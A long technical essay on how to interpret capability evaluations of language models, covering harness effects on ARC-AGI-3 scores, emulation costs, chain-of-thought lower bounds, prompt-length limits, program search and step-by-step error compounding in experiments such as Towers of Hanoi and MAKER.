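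The agents could also write far more text. A single response could contain at most 1,024 tokens, while an agent working through 30 operators makes about 60 calls of up to 512 tokens each. Few of GLM's single responses can have reached the limit, since only 11 were cut off or malformed. But the agents' extra text may still have helped, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the external memory and how much from extra computation. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, which is about inputs millions of times longer.

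### Every real computer is finite

By the strict definition, no physical computer is universal, so it may seem unfair to hold this limit against language models alone. Leaving its disk aside, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory, or roughly 130 billion bits, can be in at most 2 to the power of 130 billion states, which makes it a finite automaton too. The external memory in Schuurmans's system would also fill up eventually.

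The objection is correct, and it weakens any argument that language models are limited just because they are finite. Cui and colleagues point out that the number of states a finite automaton needs to match a summarising system may grow exponentially with the space the system works in. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a window holds a million of them, the window can contain 10^5,000,000 different texts, and being a finite automaton of that size rules out very little that anyone would want to do.

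The finiteness of real systems does little to weaken the universality argument against findings that a model can't do something. Someone who makes that argument can replace "this system can run any program" with "this system can run any program that fits in its memory". Most of the tasks that worry evaluators, such as writing a working exploit or planning an experiment, would fit.

The distinction between the arrangements still matters because some are easier to give more memory than others. The operator of an agent with an external store can add storage without changing the weights, just as a laptop's owner can add a disk without redesigning the processor. A computation that previously ran out of room may then finish. A system that relies on its context window alone usually needs a different model, or more training, before it can take in much more text. Adding storage also won't help a system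 that only summarises, because its harness never uses the storage. Anyone who sees a system fail on long tasks should therefore ask whether a user could fix the problem by changing the software.

### The same model with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 with two ways of managing its context. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on a set of games that the foundation does not publish.

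With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation gets long, it replaces older text with a summary, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so it is better to compare scores at the same setting.

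| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring Provider Adapter also cost less to run at maximum effort, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

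OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a product that includes both settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way.

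The theory earlier in this section could not have predicted the gap. Compaction is a form of summarising, the least powerful of the four arrangements in the earlier table, and both harnesses leave the model with constant memory because they show it a bounded amount of text. The gap seems to have depended on whether the model could still use what it had worked out a few moves before.

ARC Prize defends both tests. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the foundation believes a future system with general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results, clearly labelled. They are easy to mix up, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from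 the Standard harness.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

If an evaluator had used only the Standard harness and reported that GPT-6 Astra can't reliably play these games as efficiently as people do, the report would have been fair for that system but false for another with identical weights. To identify what was tested, an evaluator therefore has to give the model's name, the decoding rule and reasoning setting, the size of the context window, any external memory or tools, and what the harness keeps, summarises or deletes and when. If users can replace the harness, a failure in one harness is weak evidence about what they could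 get from the same model, unless the evaluator has reason to think that a better harness wouldn't have helped.

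## What emulation costs in steps, prompt length and search

A better harness can give a system more memory, but every system still has limited tokens, time and money. Sometimes we can calculate in advance that running a particular program would exceed those limits. The calculation should include the steps needed to run the program, the text needed to specify it and, if nobody has the program, the search for it.

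### Tokens per machine step

In the universality proofs that use a Lag system, the model must move its context window across the whole string to change one place in memory. If the simulated Turing machine uses s squares of tape, each of its steps takes at least about s tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce this number by replacing the single queue with several queues of different sizes.

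The construction splits each tape at the head into two stacks, and the machine only touches the top of each. The top few squares go into a small queue that rotates quickly. Squares further down go into larger queues, with sizes that grow by a constant factor. When a smaller queue fills up, half its contents move to the next one. Moving symbols in and out of a large queue is slow but rare, so every level adds about the same number of tokens per step on average. With m levels and a tape of s squares, one machine step takes about s^(1/m) tokens on average, up to a constant factor. For a tape of a million squares, that is roughly a million tokens per step with one level, 100 with three levels and 10 with six.

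Each extra queue needs its own attention head. Li and Wang put the number of heads in a modern language model at 1,000 to 10,000 across all layers, which would be enough to make the number of tokens per machine step almost independent of the tape's length. But they choose the weights by hand and leave open whether ordinary training could produce such a network. Brösamle and Eckstein need only one token per machine step, using a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the running time.

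Turing machines are a slow way to run ordinary software. A laptop can fetch any item in its memory with one instruction, whereas a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach it. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that a program that takes t instructions on a laptop may need about t² tokens if the model runs it by simulating a Turing machine. They design transformers that run the program without this intermediate step. The chain of thought becomes a log of everything the program writes to memory, with an address and a value in each entry. To read an address, the attention mechanism finds the latest entry for it. If the program works with numbers of w bits, each instruction takes about w tokens, or w² if it involves multiplication or division.

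Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million instructions. Ignoring constant factors, the Turing machine route needs 400 trillion tokens, while the direct route with 25-bit numbers needs 500 million. Li and colleagues also prove that such a log can't be much shorter, because writing a w-bit number in a fixed alphabet takes a number of symbols proportional to w. Even with a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits, so a 25-bit number takes two tokens. A log with one such number per instruction would still run to 40 million tokens.

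### Problems with no short chain of thought

Someone may yet find a cheaper construction than these. For some problems, though, there are proofs that every chain of thought must be long.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, study an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at only one token at a time. To determine whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, this transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows in proportion to the string. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they capture the attention of every head. If the chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer, while other bits remain free. Flipping one of those free bits changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd but leaves the transformer's answer the same,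 so a short chain can't give the correct answer for every string.

A problem can depend on every bit of its input without requiring a long chain of thought. For example, a single attention head can check whether a string consists entirely of 1s by looking for a 0. Amiri and colleagues prove that the chain must grow at least linearly with the input for multiplication, finding a median and determining whether a path connects two points in a network.

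Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, get similar results from a different idealisation, which limits how much information can pass from earlier to later parts of a text each time the model produces a token. One of their problems is deciding whether most bits in a string are 1s. When they gave their problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the length of its reasoning grew roughly in line with the length of the input. Its accuracy fell substantially when they restricted it to a small reasoning budget.

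Current systems can easily produce a chain of 10,000 tokens for an input of 10,000 symbols, so these lower bounds matter mainly to an evaluator who caps the reasoning tightly. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that some problems need much longer chains. It states that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For example, programs can solve some problems in about n⁵ steps on inputs of length n, but no program can solve them in n⁴.

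The proof builds a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program on that same text up to the time limit, and gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text. D needs only somewhat more time than the limit.

Tomlinson and colleagues apply this to chains of thought. An ordinary computer can run a transformer, and they assume it needs about n² steps per token. A problem that takes any computer at least t steps must then need a chain of at least about t/n² tokens, because otherwise a computer could solve it faster by running the transformer. So for some problems, even the shortest chain grows as n², n³ or any higher power, and no universal system can shorten every program.

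The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it rarely helps with a specific problem an evaluator cares about. Tomlinson and colleagues note that mathematicians have almost no useful unconditional lower bounds for specific problems. Even for NP-hard scheduling and routing problems, the claim that every chain of thought must grow faster than any fixed power of the input length depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

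### Running a neural network by hand

Suppose someone claims that a language model could emulate another neural network by working through its arithmetic in a chain of thought. Let the other network have one billion weights. To produce one token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so it performs about 2 billion operations. If the emulating model writes one token per operation, at 100 tokens a second, the calculation is

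2,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days

for a single token of the other network's output. An answer of 500 tokens would take 317 years.

We assumed one operation per token, but a faster rate is conceivable. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a transformer that passes its internal values through the same layers many times before it writes a token. With L passes, one written token can stand for L steps of a simulated machine, so the model can do more computation than the length of its text suggests. They offer this only as a conjecture about real language models. Even at 1,000 operations per token, our emulation would take five and a half hours to produce each token of the 500-token answer, or about 116 days in total.

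With a code tool, the model can avoid almost all of these steps. It writes a short program that loads the weights and multiplies the matrices, and a processor does the arithmetic. A processor that performs 100 billion operations a second finishes 2 billion in a fiftieth of a second. The program is about as long for a network with a trillion weights as for one with a billion, so the number of tokens the model has to write no longer limits the emulation. Running the program still takes the usual memory, time and electricity. An evaluator who ruled out an emulation because it would take 231 days per token would have to withdraw that conclusion once users could run code.

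Code helps only with steps that someone can write as code. An agent that reads a report, judges whether it is relevant and chooses what to read next may need the model at every step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many input tokens the harness adds in such cases. If each step depends only on the previous result, a harness that resends the whole history every time supplies input in proportion to the square of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps that each produce 1,000 tokens, this is about 500 million input tokens, compared with about one million for a harness that sends only the previous result.

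Too little storage also forces the model to repeat work. Zhao and colleagues analyse a computation that produces n results and then needs them again in a scrambled order. If the context and external memory together hold R results, the system needs on the order of n²/R + n model calls. With 10,000 results and room for 100, that is about a million calls, compared with tens of thousands if everything fits.

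Giving the model several steps at once can reduce some of this overhead. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chained mathematics problems and found that putting the whole task into one call greatly reduced the input text but made the answers less reliable than working step by step.

### How much a prompt can specify

The calculation for the one-billion-weight network assumed that the emulating system already had the weights. If the prompt has to supply them, its length sets a second limit. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different prompts of length L. If the model, harness and decoding rule are fixed and nothing is random, each prompt produces one behaviour, meaning one rule for responding to whatever comes next. So prompts of length L can produce at most V^L behaviours.

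A prompt of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V carries at most L × log₂V bits. For a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes. The other network's weights take up 1 gigabyte at 8 bits each, nearly 500 times as much. For almost all files of that size, no million-token prompt can specify the contents exactly.

Different files can describe networks that behave identically, for instance when only the order of their internal units differs, but this redundancy accounts for only a small part of the 8 billion bits. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the file but still leave it about 240 times too large. A longer chain of thought doesn't help either, because without randomness, the prompt and the emulating model's weights determine it completely. Random choices add bits, but those bits contain no information about the network being emulated.

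The counting argument applies only to *almost all* files because some large objects have short descriptions. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a simple random number generator filled in a network's billion weights from one starting number, a prompt could give the generator and that number in a few lines. A trained network contains much more information, but no general method can find its shortest description, so we usually can't prove that a given network has no short one.

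A prompt can also be short because the emulating model's weights already contain most of what it needs. "Answer as Sherlock Holmes would" is only a few tokens long, but a system with no knowledge of English or the stories would need many pages of instructions to speak the same way. The limit of V^L still holds, but the weights determine which behaviours the available prompts select. Behaviours common in the training text tend to have short prompts, whereas the exact weights of an unrelated network usually don't.

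External storage can also shorten the prompt. If the gigabyte of weights is on a disk that the harness can read, the prompt needs only the file's name. The system could also download the file. Given the training code and data, it could instead try to train the network again, which would avoid a long prompt but take much more computing. The evaluator therefore has to count everything the system can read during the test, of which the prompt is often the smallest part.

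Two megabytes of text is enough for a shelf of manuals, and most methods that people teach each other fit in far less. The counting argument is therefore strong against the idea that prompting can turn a model into any other network of similar size, but it doesn't rule out prompting a model to follow a procedure that an expert could write down in 50 pages.

### Searching for a program nobody has supplied

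Even if we know that a program would fit in the prompt, we still have to find it. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to do this whenever a fast check can recognise a correct solution. His universal search runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time. A program of ℓ bits gets about 2^(−ℓ) of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. If no output passes the check, the search starts the next phase, where every program gets twice as long. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time as

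2^ℓ × t

where ℓ is the length in bits of the fastest program that solves the problem, and t is the time to run it and check its answer. The factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem gets, which is why theorists regard the method as optimal up to a constant. In practice the constant is enormous. A program of 100 bits contains about as much information as 13 typed characters, and 2^100 is about 10^30. Even if the program needed only one step, a computer performing 10^18 steps a second might search for 40,000 years.

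In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that multiplies the running time by only about 5. It searches for a proof that a faster program is correct, which adds running time that grows exponentially with the length of the program and the proof. *The New AI* notes that such multiplicative or additive constants may make universal search impractical.

Training shortens the search because a trained model gives some programs a higher probability than others of the same length. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) replace 2^ℓ with 1/q, where q is the probability that the model proposes the right program. They show that the largest possible speed-up doubles with every bit of information that the training data shares with the solution. If the solution takes 100 bits to describe and training supplies 80 of them, about 2^20, or a million, possibilities remain, and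 a company could afford to try that many when writing a short piece of software.

Guessing doesn't reduce the effort a search takes. Achille and Soatto consider a search for a string of n bits in which the machine guesses the first k bits and tries every possibility for the rest. A successful run is 2^k times shorter, but only one run in 2^k succeeds. They therefore measure a system's effort by the length of a successful run divided by its probability, which stays the same however the machine divides the work between guessing and exhaustive search.

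The exponential estimate of search time also assumes that a failed attempt reveals only that it failed. A thief who hears a click for each correct digit of a lock can work out the digits one at a time instead of going through nearly every combination. The automated search that found the Llama 4 prompt had this kind of help, since Lewandowski and colleagues could check each of the 1,857 rules separately. Someone looking for a working exploit may also get useful signals, such as a program crash. The search time then depends on how informative those signals are, and Levin's formula may overstate it enormously.

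Slow checks make a search take longer. If each candidate needs a week-long laboratory experiment, testing a million candidates one after another takes about 19,000 years.

### An agent that reads its own forecast

A forecaster can't correctly predict some agents, no matter what resources it has. Suppose an agent reads a forecast of which of two buttons it will press, then presses the other, so that every forecast it reads is wrong. A system that forecasts by emulating this agent will never finish, because the emulation needs the forecast that the agent will read, and producing that forecast requires emulating the agent again.

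The agent is very easy to emulate, because its whole program is "read the forecast and do the opposite". Given any forecast, even a very weak system can work out which button the agent will press. But it can't tell the agent the right answer beforehand. This difficulty disappears if the forecaster hides its prediction from the agent.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses the same idea to prove a general limit on prediction. The predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far and then outputs the digit it did not predict. This program generates a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. If the predictor gives probabilities, the program outputs the less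 likely digit, so the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one half.

Therefore, no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually gets every computable pattern right. Ray Solomonoff's theoretical predictor is universally reliable, but no computer can run it.

Legg also shows that if a predictor can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits, its own shortest description must be at least about n bits long. This is because a program that contradicts the predictor needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. A simple predictor therefore fails to learn some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself.

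These results are weaker evidence about practical limits than they first appear. Legg proves that one simple predictor, given unlimited computing time, can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to about 5 × 10^30 steps after only 50 digits. For sequences that anyone could realistically generate, the obstacle is again the computing time the search needs. An agent that contradicts a particular model's forecasts must either see them or run a copy of the model, and few of the agents in a capability test do either.

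### Which emulations a budget rules out

The verdict on an emulation depends on what the system starts with.

| Emulation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary 1-gigabyte network, specified only by a million-token prompt | Ruled out for almost all such networks | The prompt carries about 2 megabytes |
| The same network with its weights on disk, but no code tool | Ruled out in any ordinary test | About 231 days per token at one operation per written token |
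| The same network with its weights on disk and a code tool | Possible | Only the hardware costs remain |
| A program with 100 bits that neither the prompt nor the weights supply | Ruled out if failed attempts give no clues | About 10^30 candidates |
| A method from a 50-page manual in the prompt | Possible if the steps fit the budget | The text fits easily |
| An agent that reads its forecast and does the opposite | Easy to run, impossible to forecast openly | The forecast changes the action |

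So anyone who responds to a failed test by proposing a particular program that would pass it should also show that the program fits in the prompt or storage, that the system can run it in the time allowed, and that someone can supply or find it. Arguing that some prompt must exist isn't enough.

A system that can't emulate a particular program may still be able to do the same task another way. For example, a system without enough computation to emulate a particular chess engine may still beat the same opponents with a method that needs less. To rule out every method, an evaluator would need a lower bound on the resources the task requires, and nobody has one for most tasks in capability tests.

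## How reliably models carry out programs step by step

The step counts in the previous section assume that the model gets every step right, but real models make mistakes.

### How errors compound

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that nothing corrects a mistake. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, a system has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly and about 1 chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000.

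Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |
| 99.99993% | about 990,000 | about 151,000 |

To have even odds of finishing a million steps, a system needs an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows a run ten times as long with the same odds of success. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of one-step questions, but it raises the chance of finishing a 500-step task from under 1% to about 61%.

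The formula underestimates the chance of success if the system can detect and fix its mistakes, as a programmer does when a test fails. It overestimates the chance if the error rate rises during the run. It can also be inaccurate when some steps are much harder than others, since one step that fails half the time halves the chance of success however easy the rest are. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, which the universality proofs relied on. It therefore also repeats its mistakes, so its errors aren't independent random events.

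### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires almost no thought. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the prompt supplied both the method and the facts, a wrong total could only come from a mistake in carrying out the procedure.

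The models came from the openly available Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had to answer without writing intermediate text. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the experimenters edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose. Models with over 200 billion weights performed well with a long record if it was correct, but they too did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a list full of wrong sums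 is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing older turns from the context helped the other models. This works for a running total, where the old turns no longer matter, but it could hurt performance on a task that depends on them.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, given in a single message, that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If we treat errors as independent, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps and Gemini about one per 540. A test with ten-word lists would barely have shown this difference.

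### Towers of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, had started an argument about what such failures mean. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased. In the best known, Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models had to write out every move.

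Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles but began to fail at around 7 or 8 disks, and their accuracy then fell to almost zero. Near the collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. When the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

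Critics replied that the test measured something else. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that Towers of Hanoi has long solutions but makes each move easy to choose, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. It reports a preliminary test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The full list of 32,767 moves, at several tokens each, wouldn't have fitted into the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that the original experiments included unsolvable puzzles.

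In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the larger versions of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people over a river. They kept their main conclusion, because the models usually went wrong long before they ran out of space for their output. In the 8-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move came around move 40. The models also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves.

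This is a good answer to the objection about token limits. It also shows that simple compounding can't be the whole explanation. If the models made errors at a constant rate and typically made their first mistake around move 40, the rate would be about 2% per move, and they would solve the 31-move puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves of the 10-disk puzzle but fewer than 50 of the 12-disk one, so its error rate must have depended on the size of the puzzle. Randomness in choosing tokens didn't cause the mistakes either, because DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when the experimenters removed it.

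The two sides disagree more about what "reasoning" means than about the facts. Shojaee and colleagues take models' failure to follow a supplied algorithm as evidence of a limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that a model that follows the right plan for dozens of moves has the plan but fails to carry it out. The second description is more useful for a capability evaluation because it suggests a remedy to try, which is to change how the system carries out the plan.

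### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning.

The harness called the model afresh for every move. Each prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, the current position, the previous move and a strategy with two instructions:

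- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replied with the next move and the new position, which the harness put into the next prompt. The model never saw a long record of earlier moves, so its old mistakes could not mislead it. In trial runs, its error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The rising error rate in the Apple experiments therefore probably came more from writing the whole solution in one go than from the number of disks.

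Even if a model is asked for only one move at a time, 99.9% accuracy per move gives it about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of a perfect run. So the harness sampled each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other answer, with k set to 3. If the replies were A, A, B, A, A, the vote would end after the fifth, with A leading by four to one.

Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance that the right answer wins by assuming the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with one another. If each reply is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

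pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k at 3, raising p from 99% to 99.9% cuts the vote's error rate from about one in a million moves to about one in a billion, and raises the chance that the whole run succeeds from about a third to 99.9%. The lead a vote requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer run adds little computation per move.

Voting only helps if the replies don't share the same mistake. The harness therefore discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In some replies, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the largest disk for the top one. If that misreading had been more common than the correct reading, further votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

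Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped Gemma3 12B keep its running total. A likely reason is that when a model adds numbers without writing out intermediate steps, its most common answer is often wrong. The records also contained the model's earlier totals, whereas MAKER started each call with a clean prompt.

The result shows that a model weaker than those in the Apple experiments could carry out a procedure thousands of times longer in a better harness. It also brings practice closer to the universality proofs. A model that is right only 99.9% of the time can still run a very long program if the harness can isolate the steps and the right answer is the most common one at each step. The result is little evidence of problem-solving ability, and Meyerson and colleagues don't claim otherwise. People supplied the strategy and split the task into moves, and a few lines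 of ordinary code could produce the same list.

Many useful tasks don't come divided into small steps with answers that software can compare. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to break up a multiplication. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. They leave open how many important tasks can't be broken up this way.

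### Tracing abstract machines

Models have probably seen the solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle many times in training. For *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead wrote most of their 115 tasks themselves. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks sets of strings, called languages, by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton, and context-free languages need one with a stack. Context-sensitive languages need a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than the input, and the highest level needs an unrestricted Turing machine.

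In a typical task, the prompt lists the rules of a machine and an input such as "abba". The model must report how many steps the machine takes, its final state and how many marks it leaves on the tape. The answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

Dong and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier, without tools. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 27.8% overall, although its scores at the separate levels average closer to 26%. GPT-5 scored 20%. Ordinary programs solved every task in under a millisecond, while the models took between about 10 seconds and 6 minutes.

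Dong and colleagues say that performance falls strictly with each level of the hierarchy, but their results don't fit this. The scores for o3 are 33%, 21%, 29%, 25% and 22% from the lowest level to the highest, with context-free languages split into two groups. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular languages, which should be the easiest. This isn't surprising, because for a single short input, the level of the language matters less than how many steps the model has to trace and how much it has to keep track of.

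The tasks themselves may also cause some of the failures. In the example Dong and colleagues print, two different rules apply to the same state and symbol, and only the comments beside them suggest which to use when, so a careful person could give a different answer from the official one.

The models did better with more attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 got 12.5% of the tasks right on a single attempt. With 32 attempts, it got 39.1% right when a perfect checker picked out any correct answer, but only 17.4% when the answer was chosen by majority vote. So on many tasks the model sometimes produced the right answer, but a wrong answer was more common. Dong and colleagues estimate that the model would need over 10,000 attempts per task to reach 90%, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

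They also had DeepSeek V3.1 grade the failed answers. It generally gave higher marks for terminology and format than for applying the machine's rules, which suggests that the models identified the task correctly but made mistakes in carrying it out. DeepSeek V3.1 itself scored 12.5% on these tasks, so its grades are doubtful, but they agree with what Sinha and colleagues found by other means.

### Inferring a program from examples

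In all these experiments, the experimenters supplied the procedure or the models already knew it. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) instead tested models on hidden programs. The model saw a few inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for a new input.

The hidden programs ran on a tiny universal machine with five kinds of instruction. Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long and gave shorter ones more prior weight. After each example, they removed the programs that contradicted it. The remaining weights gave an exact probability for every possible answer.

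Suppose only three programs fit the examples, and their weights are 1/64, 1/256 and 1/256. If the first would output 1 and the other two would output 0, then 1 has twice as much weight behind it as 0. The best forecast on average is then a two-thirds chance of 1, provided the programs really come from this distribution.

The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, and larger models tended to be more accurate. But their probabilities matched the exact ones poorly, and larger models did no better on this. Ozelim and Zenil could measure the probabilities in 46 cases, and in 45 of them the model was further from the exact probabilities than a simple baseline that picks 0, 1 or "end" at random at every step. As models saw more examples, they also failed one task they had solved before for every two they newly solved, compared with one for every nine for the exact method.

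The poor match is weak evidence that the models can't infer programs. The prompt specified that one fixed program had produced the examples, but it didn't describe the machine or the weights, so a model had no reason to favour programs that happen to be short on that machine. Ozelim and Zenil accept this and say the poor match doesn't show irrationality. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can work out a hidden rule should look mainly at accuracy. The lost answers are more worrying, because a system that drops a correct rule when it sees further evidence is hard to rely on.

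### What a failure to follow a program implies

A score on a task with many steps can mix three abilities.

| Ability | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Following a program | The procedure and an input | The result of carrying it out |
| Inferring a program | Examples of inputs and outputs | The output for a new input |
| Writing code | A description of the task | A program that a computer then runs |

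A model's failure to follow a long program is very weak evidence about whether it can write one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not list the moves for Towers of Hanoi with 10 disks but was among the models that wrote working code for 15. The code is a few lines long however many disks there are, so the model's errors have little chance to compound, and the computer running it makes almost none. Success on this puzzle is still poor evidence that a model can write code for an unfamiliar problem, since its training text probably contained the solution. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in defence of testing without tools. Such tests make sense for studying what a model can do unaided, but they can't support a claim about a product that runs code.

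Following a program and inferring one are more closely connected. To infer a program without tools, a model has to check possible rules against the examples and then apply the one it picks, and both steps require following a procedure. A model that makes mistakes after three or four steps will therefore struggle to infer any but the simplest rules, while one that fails only after several hundred may infer short programs well. If the model has a code tool, it can run code to check each candidate rule, so inferring a program depends much less on how reliably the model can follow steps itself.

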